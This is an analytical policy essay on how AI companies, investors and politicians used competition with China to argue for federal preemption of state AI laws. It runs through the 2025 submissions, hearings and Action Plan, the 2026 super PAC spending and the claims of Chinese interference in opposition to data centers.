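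OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), on 13 January, a week before DeepSeek released R1. The Blueprint already proposed that companies that volunteered to work with federal agencies on evaluations should "receive preemption from state-by-state regulations" on the risks those agencies handled. Lehane told OSTP that his proposals came from the Blueprint, except the one on copyright, which updated it. The liability protections seem to have been new in March.

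OpenAI's reasons changed more than its requests did. In its January Blueprint, OpenAI relied heavily on a comparison with cars, blaming regulation for stunting the British car industry. It cited the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of each car with a flag. The Blueprint already mentioned China, mainly as a competitor for $175 billion of investment. On copyright, OpenAI complained that developers "in other countries" ignored owners' rights and warned that other economies would benefit, but it did not name China there or say that America would lose the race.

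The shorter American lead somewhat strengthened the case for lighter rules, and reusing an old request is not wrong in itself. But DeepSeek's R1 was not evidence that state laws were causing a delay.

### Meta's answer to China: open models

Meta was mainly worried about limits on open-weight models, such as its Llama models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In the submission it gave to Platformer, Meta called open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". It warned that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds".

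Meta used competition with China to oppose a rule that would be aimed partly at China. Its argument makes sense if winning means worldwide adoption, because developers who can't get a free American model may build on a free Chinese one. If winning means reaching AGI first, the argument makes much less sense, because Chinese developers can download American models too. Platformer noted that Meta didn't mention researchers' use of Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

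Meta's request also predated R1. In March 2024, the company told the Commerce Department that open models made innovation cheaper, could help poorer countries develop, and were already in use at US agencies (Meta, 2024). Other companies made similar arguments for open models in 2025. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, argued that open development could perform as well as closed development and spread the benefits more widely, according to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face submits open source blueprint challenging Big Tech*.

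Meta also complained that differing state rules raised its costs, and asked for an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Such an order could state the administration's view, but it could not bind the courts that decide fair use cases.

### Google, Microsoft, investors and trade groups

Google asked for much of what OpenAI did, including preemption of state laws on frontier models. It also wanted a national privacy law, and argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. It wrote of a "global AI competition" and warned that the American lead "is not assured", but named China only in a passage about patents. Google said that foreign companies, some of them Chinese, held a growing share of US patents on AI and could use wrongly granted patents to block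 American developers. It therefore wanted to preserve a procedure for challenging patents. The procedure would help any company facing a weak patent claim, whether or not the patent's owner was Chinese.

Google also argued that some disclosure rules could give adversaries a "roadmap" for getting around a model's safeguards. The strength of this objection depends on what a rule requires companies to disclose. Publishing technical weaknesses might well help an attacker, but publishing a general safety policy probably wouldn't.

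According to Meyer's account of a blog post by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, the company wanted more countries in the top tier of the chip diffusion rule, but also more money to enforce the part that restricted advanced chips to trusted data centers. Microsoft used China as a reason to enforce the rule, since Smith was concerned that Chinese companies were renting powerful chips from small data centers in Asia and the Middle East. Microsoft would also benefit commercially if customers had to move from those small competitors to large, certified providers. Google opposed the diffusion rule outright, saying that it imposed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies.

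Andreessen Horowitz wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI models, and lawmakers to punish harmful uses without regulating how companies develop models. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) warned of surrendering American leadership to other countries, "particularly China", and said DeepSeek's R1 showed how "failing to prioritize competitiveness" might let other nations catch up. R1 is weak evidence for that. Neither Congress nor California had passed a law like SB 1047 when DeepSeek released it, so such a law cannot have helped DeepSeek catch up.

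TechNet (2025), a trade group of technology executives, asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until the country had national standards. This was narrower than the ten-year moratorium that Congress considered later that year. TechNet cited China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030 and the success of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but not DeepSeek.

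Parts of TechNet's submission closely match OpenAI's documents. Both organizations propose "AI Economic Zones", and TechNet describes them in the words of OpenAI's January Blueprint, as zones "created by local, state and the federal government together with industry". Both also offer the government "learnings and access, where appropriate" in exchange for preemption. TechNet's letter is dated two days before OpenAI's, so it isn't clear who wrote that phrase first. Because of this overlap, officials should not count the two submissions as independent support for the same idea.

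Some companies with little stake in the race with China also wanted preemption. PYMNTS reports that Uber and JPMorgan Chase both asked for it to avoid differing state rules. Companies can therefore object to a patchwork of state rules on ordinary business grounds, without mentioning China. Not every industry group emphasized preemption. The first recommendation from BSA (2025), a software trade association, was for federal agencies to adopt AI more efficiently and securely.

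| Submission | Main requests | Wording on China | Older than R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, signed by Lehane | Preemption, liability protections, fair use | China gains from regulatory and copyright "arbitrage" | Yes, except apparently the liability protections |
| Meta, as reported by Platformer and PYMNTS | No export controls on open models, an order on fair use, fewer differing state rules | Open models are "essential" to beating China | Yes for open models; unclear for the rest |
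| Google | Preemption, fair use, no developer liability for misuse | Named only in connection with patents | Partly; Google opposed SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Microsoft, as reported by Meyer | Larger top tier for chip exports, stricter enforcement | Chinese companies rent chips through a gray market | Barely; the diffusion rule was days older than R1 |
| Andreessen Horowitz, by Ramaswamy and colleagues | Federal lead, no rules on model development, protection for training | Risk of surrendering leadership, "particularly" to China | Yes for opposition to rules on development |
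| TechNet | Preemption, moratorium on state frontier laws | China's 2030 goal and Alibaba's Qwen | Partly; some wording matches the January Blueprint |

### Critics and defenders

Anthropic also cited DeepSeek, but to argue for government testing of models and tighter chip controls. Several nonprofit groups also questioned what the large developers wanted. The Center for AI Policy, which focuses on catastrophic risks, proposed federal legislation limited to large models that could threaten national security, according to IAPP. The center described most other AI systems as "relatively benign". Its proposal would address much of the industry's complaint, because the rules would be national and would not apply to most small companies, but they would still apply to the frontier developers.

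The Center for Democracy & Technology urged the White House to address present harms as well, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. OMI, a critic of concentration in the AI industry, rejected the goal of American dominance. It argued that relying on a handful of companies for essential services leaves societies "vulnerable to foreign attacks". This is a security argument for more competition at home, the opposite of the one Facebook prepared in 2018 against being broken up.

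Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, a commentary supporting the request, warned that a patchwork of restrictive state laws risked "forfeiting industry leadership to China". It cited DeepSeek and Manus, another Chinese AI product, as signs that China was closing the gap. Like OpenAI's submission, the commentary offers better evidence that the US lead was short than that state laws would shorten it.

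### What the Action Plan adopted

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, called the AI race "America's to win" and gave companies much, but not all, of what they had asked for.

Companies got only part of what they wanted on state laws. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* notes that the White House's plan "does not directly call for preemption". Instead, the White House wanted agencies to consider a state's approach to AI regulation when deciding on funding, according to AGORA's summary in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). This can put pressure on states, but it leaves their laws in force. President Trump went further in his speech announcing the plan, calling for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states" (quoted in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

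The White House supported open models, as Meta and others had urged. It wrote that open models could have "geostrategic value", which is close to Meta's argument that the world should build on American models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described this support as unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

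The plan also backed faster construction of AI infrastructure and wider government use of AI, which nearly all the large companies had requested. OpenAI got only part of the trade it had proposed on testing. According to AGORA, the plan included evaluations of foreign models and national security assessments, but it did not offer liability protections to companies that took part. The plan also included some measures that safety groups favor, such as research on interpretability (how models work internally) and on biosecurity.

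The plan took no position on whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, but Trump supported OpenAI's copyright argument in his speech. He said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from, and that China did not pay for them.

### Why a match does not prove influence

The administration had made its priorities clear before it read the companies' submissions, so similarities between their requests and the plan don't show that companies wrote it. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported in March that officials already saw beating China as a major priority and were dismantling Biden's safety policies. OpenAI's submission opens by quoting Trump's executive order and then quotes Vance. On data center funding, Lehane said he supported solutions "already proposed by this Administration". In those cases, OpenAI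 may have been following the White House's lead.

Better evidence of influence would be a policy that officials had opposed until companies asked for it, or distinctive wording from a submission that reappeared in the plan. The plan's support for open models is the best candidate, because some officials had doubts about it. But Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz had all asked for it, so it's hard to credit one company. The absence of liability protections is evidence that the industry didn't simply dictate the text, though it could still have influenced other parts.

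### The autumn request on regulatory reform

Under the plan, OSTP was to ask the public which federal regulations were holding back AI (Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*). OSTP did so that autumn. NetChoice (2025), a trade group for internet companies, replied that it "wholeheartedly" applauded the plan.

Lehane (2025) replied for OpenAI on 27 October, and this time his main argument about China concerned electricity. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. To close this "electron gap", he wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, with tax credits for manufacturers and faster environmental permits. Solar and wind plants produce at full capacity only part of the time, so the gap in electricity generated depends on what kinds of plants each country built.

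OpenAI still wanted preemption of state rules on frontier model safety, in return for voluntary work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. Lehane now explained why OpenAI was not proposing binding federal rules first. He said national standards for frontier models were "still nascent" and regulation should not outpace them. This partly answers the objection that The Verge's reporter had raised in March, since premature rules could require tests that turn out to be useless. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to know whether voluntary testing would be enough, and OpenAI wanted companies to receive preemption before that question was settled.

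Other requests would have made safety work easier. Lehane asked for exemptions from export licensing so that companies could test models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks without long delays. He also asked for legal immunity for companies that test whether their models can produce child sexual abuse material, under protocols cleared by the Justice Department or a similar body. He did not repeat the copyright request.

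## How did the argument figure in the campaign to override state laws?

OpenAI acknowledged in its March 2025 submission that overriding state AI laws would take an act of Congress. Between May and July 2025, the House and Senate considered a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of AI laws, but Congress struck it out. Supporters tried again with a defense bill late that year, and President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws in December. A new preemption bill was in draft by June 2026.

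A Senate hearing on 8 May 2025 gives the fullest public record of how executives and senators argued the case. The China argument came mainly from the senators. The executives agreed, but when they discussed state laws, they usually complained about the patchwork of differing rules and didn't mention China.

### Cruz sets the terms

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the hearing as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. He had chosen the remedy before anyone testified, saying in the committee's notice, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), that the hearing would examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation and secure American dominance.

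He heard from four executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. No state official or independent researcher testified. The executives' companies do a lot of business with each other, including a contract worth nearly $12 billion between CoreWeave and OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected witnesses would be.

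Cruz opened by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race", according to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He said President Biden's approach to AI had inspired state legislators to propose costly rules, and he promised a bill to "prevent needless state overregulation". As a precedent, he cited a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes, which he described as lasting ten years. The comparison is loose because the moratorium limited certain state taxes but did not stop states from regulating what companies did online.

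Most of Cruz's evidence was about Europe. He said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, a difference he attributed mainly to technology and shale gas. He also said that only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups goes to companies in the European Union. Even if regulation explains much of that gap, the comparison doesn't show that American rules would help China. That conclusion also depends on the third step of the argument, that Chinese developers escape similar rules, and Cruz's opening statement did not address how China regulates AI.

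After the hearing, Ted Cruz told Fox News Digital that losing the race to China would be "catastrophic" (Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). That supports the first step of the argument, that the lead matters, but it does not help distinguish harmful state laws from harmless ones.

### What the executives said about regulation

Cruz asked the witnesses how much a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's would harm America's chances of "winning the race for AI". Altman said it would be "disastrous", and Su agreed. Smith warned that preapproval requirements, "including at state levels", would slow innovation. Intrator said a patchwork of rules would cause friction.

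Cruz gave SB 1047 as his example of such a system, calling it a "DMV for AI model registration", after the state offices that license drivers. He also said that it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". Neither description fits, because the bill would have left the decision to release a model with the developer, who could face a lawsuit afterwards, and both chambers of the California legislature passed it before Newsom vetoed it. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, then said he knew of nobody on the committee who was proposing the European-style preapproval that the executives had condemned.

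Altman did offer some evidence that prior approval causes delay. He told Senator Eric Schmitt that OpenAI's staff had a running joke about launching new features that were "not available in the EU", because of the long process required there before a model's release. He warned of being "some number of months behind" other countries. Schmitt then estimated that China was perhaps two to six months behind the United States on language models. If an American approval process took as long as Europe's, it could erase much of that lead.

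However, Altman was describing a delay in selling a product to Europeans. OpenAI could keep training models and selling them elsewhere during that delay. An American approval process would cost developers more because it would delay sales in their home market. How much it would slow research depends on whether developers needed approval before training a model or only before releasing it.

Smith gave the clearest figure for a delay within the United States, and it concerned a federal rule. He said Microsoft usually obtained state and local permits for its data centers in six to nine months, while the federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months. No witness gave a comparable estimate for any state AI law.

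The executives' answers to Senator Tim Sheehy also suggest that state AI laws were not their main worry. He asked each of them to say in about five words what they needed from the government to win the race, and none of them mentioned the states. Smith wanted more electricians and broader AI education, Intrator wanted it to be easier to build large projects, Su wanted policies that would help companies run faster, and Altman asked for help with the supply chain and "sensible policy".

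### China or the patchwork?

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, began the hearing's most direct exchange about a patchwork of state laws. She said that states including California and Texas had considered burdensome AI laws while the American lead over China was shrinking to about six months. She then asked Altman how a patchwork would affect American competitiveness.

Altman said differing state rules would be "quite bad". He found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, and said they would slow OpenAI down at a time when that was in nobody's interest. He preferred a single, light federal framework. Lummis had made the link to China, which Altman neither repeated nor disputed.

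In his written statement, Intrator argued that differing state rules would raise costs and put American companies at a "competitive disadvantage" in the global AI race. For example, he said, states might define the same terms differently, so companies would have to design different products for different states. He also said the burden would fall hardest on newer companies like CoreWeave. He did not name a state law that had had these effects or estimate what they would cost. The other three did not discuss state AI laws in their prepared statements, although Smith repeatedly brought up China when arguing for research funding, open government data and chip exports.

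Cruz came close to proposing the moratorium in his last question, when he asked whether the witnesses would support a "10-year learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one light federal approach "sounds great to me". Su wanted an aligned federal approach with "really thoughtful regulation", and Intrator agreed with Altman and Su. Smith liked the idea of giving the country time and said the federal government should lead on product safety and reviews before release.

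None of the four mentioned China in their answers. Each endorsed a federal approach to replace state rules, rather than a bare moratorium. Smith even assumed that the government would carry out some kind of safety review.

OpenAI was more direct in writing, telling the White House in March and Newsom in August that differing state laws favored Chinese companies. In March it also cited DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that the American lead was narrowing. When Cruz asked Altman in May how big a deal DeepSeek was, Altman replied, "Not a huge deal." He also said that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time", so his answer is compatible with OpenAI's March claim, but the company had given R1 more weight when it was asking for preemption.

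### Altman's request for licensing in 2023

Two years before the Commerce hearing, Altman had asked the Senate for a form of prior approval. On 16 May 2023, he testified to a Judiciary subcommittee about the risks of AI. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. He also wanted developers to test their models internally and with outsiders before release.

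Altman went further when senators questioned him. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that he would first create a new agency that could license the most capable systems and revoke those licenses. If companies needed a license to release a model, they would need the government's prior approval.

Senator Lindsey Graham raised China at that hearing too, saying Congress would never get regulation right unless it did something about Chinese AI research. Altman replied that there had to be controls with "global effect", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He had already told another senator that the United States could get other countries to accept common standards, partly because of its power over the chip supply chain. In 2023, then, he treated foreign competition as a reason to extend regulation abroad, but in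 2025 he warned senators who worried about China that regulation could go too far.

Altman's position changed, but he did not reverse himself completely. His 2023 proposal covered only the most capable models, while Cruz had asked him about a "heavy handed" system. When Schatz asked in 2025 whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that some policy was good. He said he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works". He wanted federal rules in both 2023 and 2025.

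Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the 2025 hearing a notable shift in posture for Altman and some other industry leaders. The audience had also changed, and Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. Between the hearings, Chinese models had improved, ChatGPT had grown to more than 500 million weekly users, and President Trump had returned to office. These changes could explain the shift, but OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, so at least its resistance to state safety rules began before Trump returned.

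### The moratorium in Congress

OpenAI, Google and Meta backed a moratorium on state AI laws, while Anthropic opposed it. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed for preemption, as did trade groups including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had used the China argument against antitrust bills in 2021.

The moratorium was much broader than the China argument could justify. By March 2025, states had passed or were considering many kinds of AI law, as Bloomberg Government described in its commentary on OpenAI's request. Colorado had imposed duties on companies that develop or use "high risk" AI systems, and 18 new California laws had taken effect that year, many about particular uses of AI. A law on how employers use AI to screen job applicants has little effect on how fast OpenAI can train its next model.

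The moratorium's ten-year term was also hard to reconcile with developers' own timetable. In his written statement for the May hearing, Altman said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. If the race is to build AGI first and he was right, a moratorium passed in 2025 would have kept states from enforcing their laws for about six years after the race ended.

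A long moratorium makes more sense if winning means worldwide adoption, because a contest for customers could easily last a decade. Smith told Cruz that the most important factor was whose technology the rest of the world adopted, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defined winning similarly. But Smith also said that other countries would use American AI only if they could trust it. State safety rules might increase that trust or might just raise costs, and neither Smith nor Cruz tried to work out which effect would be larger.

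### Objections from both parties

Congress struck out the moratorium in July, and some Republicans voted against the moratorium. Senators who wanted to beat China did not necessarily support every measure that companies justified on those grounds. After the May hearing, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the Commerce Committee, had sent Altman a written question about OpenAI's claim that America would lose its advantage to China unless developers could train on copyrighted work. She argued that protecting property rights had helped make America a technological leader, and asked whether he wanted the country to treat intellectual property more as China does.

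Blackburn's question exposes a weakness in the China argument, which depends on the premise that a protection only holds the country back in the race. If a protection also helps Americans to innovate, as she believed property rights do, then dropping it could make the country less competitive. Altman did not repeat the warning about China in his written reply. He said existing law, including fair use, had struck a good balance and that the country should stand by it.

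Blackburn was open to preemption. At the 2023 hearing she had complained that Congress had never passed a national privacy law that overrides state ones, and said it needed to put such foundations in place. She could therefore support federal standards that replace state laws and still object to removing state laws before those standards were in place.

State officials also objected. Newsom had already given one reason in his veto message for SB 1047, where he wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act. The moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing such a law even if Congress never passed a federal one.

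In an op-ed described by Axios, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called the idea that regulation would make America lose the race to China a "fraud" by companies that just want to make a profit. An aide said Murphy had visited Silicon Valley in March, where AI companies and venture capitalists both told him that everything was worth it to win against China. The aide said Murphy wrote the op-ed in part because he was skeptical of that message and because Congress had nearly passed the moratorium.

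Murphy agreed that America should want the jobs and political power that come with leading in AI, and that American standards are preferable to Chinese ones. But he thought the industry's approach would probably deliver neither. He also wrote that leaders such as Altman had supported regulation when they were in his office, then backed away from it after Trump's return.

"Fraud" implies that the executives don't believe what they say, and Murphy's evidence doesn't show that. People can change their minds, and a claim that serves a company's profits can still be true. He made a better point when he wrote that Google, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic were hurrying to deploy AGI to beat each other to market. If so, some of the pressure on each company to move fast comes from its American rivals, and a rule that bound them all equally would relieve that pressure. It would not relieve the pressure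 from Chinese developers, and the two sides dispute how much of the total comes from China.

### The case for one national rule

There is a good case for a single national rule that has nothing to do with China, and one person who made it, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, wanted strict regulation. He testified beside Altman in 2023 and called for a government safety review before any AI system is widely deployed. He also warned that if each jurisdiction, such as Missouri or California, had its own policies, companies might have to train a separate model for each one. Training is expensive and uses a lot of energy, so the public would bear some of the waste as well.

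This applies most strongly to rules about how a model must behave or what data it may be trained on. A developer can comply with a disclosure law such as SB 53 without retraining a model. But complying with 50 disclosure laws that have different definitions, deadlines and reporting agencies would take staff time that could go into safety work, and would burden small companies more than large ones.

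A second reason is that California's legislature could in effect set AI policy for the whole country, as Bloomberg Government pointed out. People in Ohio or Texas would live under that policy without having voted for the legislature's members. A federal law would at least come from Congress, which voters in every state elect.

Smith added a third reason at the May hearing, using the history of privacy law. The United States never passed a national privacy law, while Europe passed two. Most American companies of any size now follow European privacy rules across the United States because doing so is more efficient. Smith concluded that "you must do something" because a country cannot influence the world's rules if it has none of its own to offer.

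All three reasons support a federal law that sets its own rules. A moratorium that blocked state laws without replacing them would spare companies the duplication, but it would not give voters in other states a say in the rules, and it would leave America with even less to offer as a model abroad.

Writing the federal law would also be difficult. A Bloomberg Government commentary warned that a broad definition of AI could accidentally override state rules on older technology, while a narrow one could miss the systems Congress had in mind. It suggested that Congress could override only state laws on training, testing and deploying frontier models, and leave states to regulate uses such as job interviews. That division would remove most of the conflict over frontier models, though the commentary said the line would be hard to draw in practice.

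### From the defense bill to the bills of 2026

In late 2025, supporters of preemption tried and failed to attach it to a defense bill. The bill would have placed preemption alongside national security measures, but that was not evidence that state AI laws were a security problem.

President Trump issued his executive order on state AI laws that December. An executive order generally cannot cancel a state law by itself, and states kept legislating. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act the same month.

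By June 2026, the proposals had become more modest. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported on a draft that would override state laws related to AI development for three years. The draft fits the China argument better than the moratorium did. It targets AI development, where a delay could matter most in a race to AGI, and it would expire soon enough for Congress to check whether the threat from China still justified it. But state laws on AI development include the frontier safety laws, so the draft could suspend the rules that deal with the most serious risks.

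As of December 2026, the main frontier AI bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in force, so developers would get a federal minimum but not the single national rule they had asked for. Transformer describes three of the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much as Altman proposed in 2023. None of the three has become law.

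## Who paid to spread the argument, and did it persuade voters?

The companies and investors who wanted Congress to override state AI laws also took their case to the public. Meta funded an advocacy group that ran ads about the race with China. OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz funded the largest AI super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. But most of the AI super PACs' ads didn't mention AI, so the 2026 elections were a poor test of whether the China argument persuades voters. In polls, most Americans prefer safety rules to faster AI development, though the answers depend on how pollsters describe the choice.

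### Advertising the race

Andreessen Horowitz was blunter about China with the public than with legislators. Its formal letter against SB 1047 barely mentioned China. According to Transformer, the firm also funded Stop SB 1047, a campaign website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

Meta funded the American Edge Project, a policy advocacy group. Transformer reported that in 2025 the group paid for television and Facebook ads about AI competition with China, which urged Americans to "protect America's competitive edge". That slogan covers only the first step of the China argument, that the lead matters. The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, connected the argument to regulation, saying that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

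*China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a 2026 WIRED report that a group backed by tech figures had paid influencers to make videos portraying China as a technological threat. Such advertising is harder to recognize than a television commercial because viewers may take an influencer's video for a personal opinion unless the influencer clearly discloses the payment.

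### Leading the Future and its four main donors

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, started in August 2025 as a $100 million network. Fortune (2025) reported that it promised to support friendly candidates from both parties and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 to reward allies in both parties and punish opponents.

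Almost all of the super PAC's early money came from four people. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses federal election filings, shows that it had raised $75.54 million by 31 March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million. The Brockmans gave as individuals, and the tracker does not list OpenAI among the top donors.

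In April the network claimed a much larger total, announcing that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference is probably in Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that had about $50 million in cash by August. The nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' election spending.

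Build American AI buys ads about issues instead of candidates. It began in October 2025 with a campaign for federal rather than state regulation of AI. By August 2026, it was planning to spend millions of dollars defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, as Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported.

Meta set up two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California and another to support state candidates who share its positions. A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Meta owns data center campuses in Texas, where legislators plan to take up data centers in 2027. State elections also mattered more to Meta after Congress rejected the moratorium, because states could keep enforcing their AI laws.

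### What the candidate ads told voters

American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, used China in an ad before the Texas primary in March 2026. The ad promoted Chris Gober, a former lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, as a "MAGA warrior" who supported technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 airing it, and Gober won the nomination. The ad invoked competition with China, but it didn't explicitly mention AI, argue against any rule, or reveal that its sponsor wanted to override state AI laws.

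The network's television ad for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable. The parts of the ad that The Texas Tribune describes didn't mention AI or China. She made the China argument on her own website, where her listed priorities included cutting regulations to ensure AI dominance over China. Jace Yarbrough, whom American Mission also backed, applied the argument to energy, telling the newspaper that tying "our own hands" would give China the advantage.

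Most ads from AI super PACs, on both sides of the regulation debate, avoided mentioning AI. The Texas Tribune connects this to polls in which most voters were skeptical of the technology and did not want data centers nearby. An ad that explained its sponsor's goal might have hurt the candidate it was meant to help.

### The money for regulation

Public First, the main rival network, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit. The company did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PACs.

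Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money for the nonprofit Public First Action could not be used on elections. The gift may still free other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors either, so outsiders can't trace all of the money on this side.

Candidates backed by Public First also brought up China. Its Democratic arm spent close to $150,000 on Colin Allred, a former Texas congressman who wanted to leave state AI laws in force and use export controls on chips to win the AI race with China. Its Republican arm spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, who wanted American dominance over China and "uniform regulations across the country". Mealer also supported President Trump's legislative framework, a proposal for Congress to override burdensome state laws. Public First Action wants to preserve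 the states' authority, so even a voter who knew who paid for Mealer's ads could have misjudged her position on overriding state laws.

### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The two networks' most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, where Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, finished second to Micah Lasher. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, or about 42 percent of everything they spent on primaries.

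Bores's defeat is weak evidence that voters rejected AI regulation. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and in a crowded race voters had many other reasons to prefer one candidate to another. Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by roughly two to one, so his defeat does show that a large advantage in super PAC money was not enough to elect a well-known advocate of regulation.

A few months earlier, the White House had pressured Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he criticized AI super PAC money during his campaign for the state Senate and won. Defying the industry didn't prevent his victory, but one local race doesn't establish that it wins votes.

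The networks' overall records in the primaries were much better than the New York result. According to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 primaries and lost one, and Public First's had won 10 of 11. But both networks could win almost all their races because they rarely backed opposing candidates. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI groups were supporting people who already agreed with them. A high win rate may therefore reflect how a network chose its candidates more than how many votes it changed.

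### Blaming China for opposition to data centers

In spring 2026, supporters of the AI industry began invoking China to attack their critics as well as particular rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, hosted a panel with two Chinese scientists on the "existential threat" from AI and called for more international cooperation. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* presented his participation as a sign that a foreign campaign against American data centers was gaining influence. Kelly, of the American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated push and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

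Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting another country set the global standard. But the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, which Bessent would lead, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Transformer. If American officials can discuss AI risks with China without serving its interests, a senator can too.

In the original China argument, OpenAI claimed that certain laws would help China, which a critic can test by looking at what those laws require. Kelly instead questioned where opposition to data centers came from. A complaint about electricity bills may be correct even if Chinese accounts repeat it.

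The claim spread quickly. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that opposition to data centers was "not organic and local" and that some of it was foreign-sourced "dark money", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). In June, the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on alleged foreign propaganda campaigns.

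OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) provided some of the best evidence of Chinese interference. It described banning a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for posts in English and Chinese, then published the posts while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI needs data centers and benefits if people distrust their opponents, but unlike outsiders, it can read the accounts' prompts. But the campaign had little reach, and independent researchers still considered the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026).

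Industry groups also offered weaker evidence, pointing to foreign social media pages, including "Indiana Life", a Facebook account based in Bangladesh with 44,000 followers that repeatedly criticized data centers (Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026)). The page's location suggests its operators were not Indiana residents worried about data centers, but it doesn't show that China paid them. They could have been seeking clicks on a popular subject.

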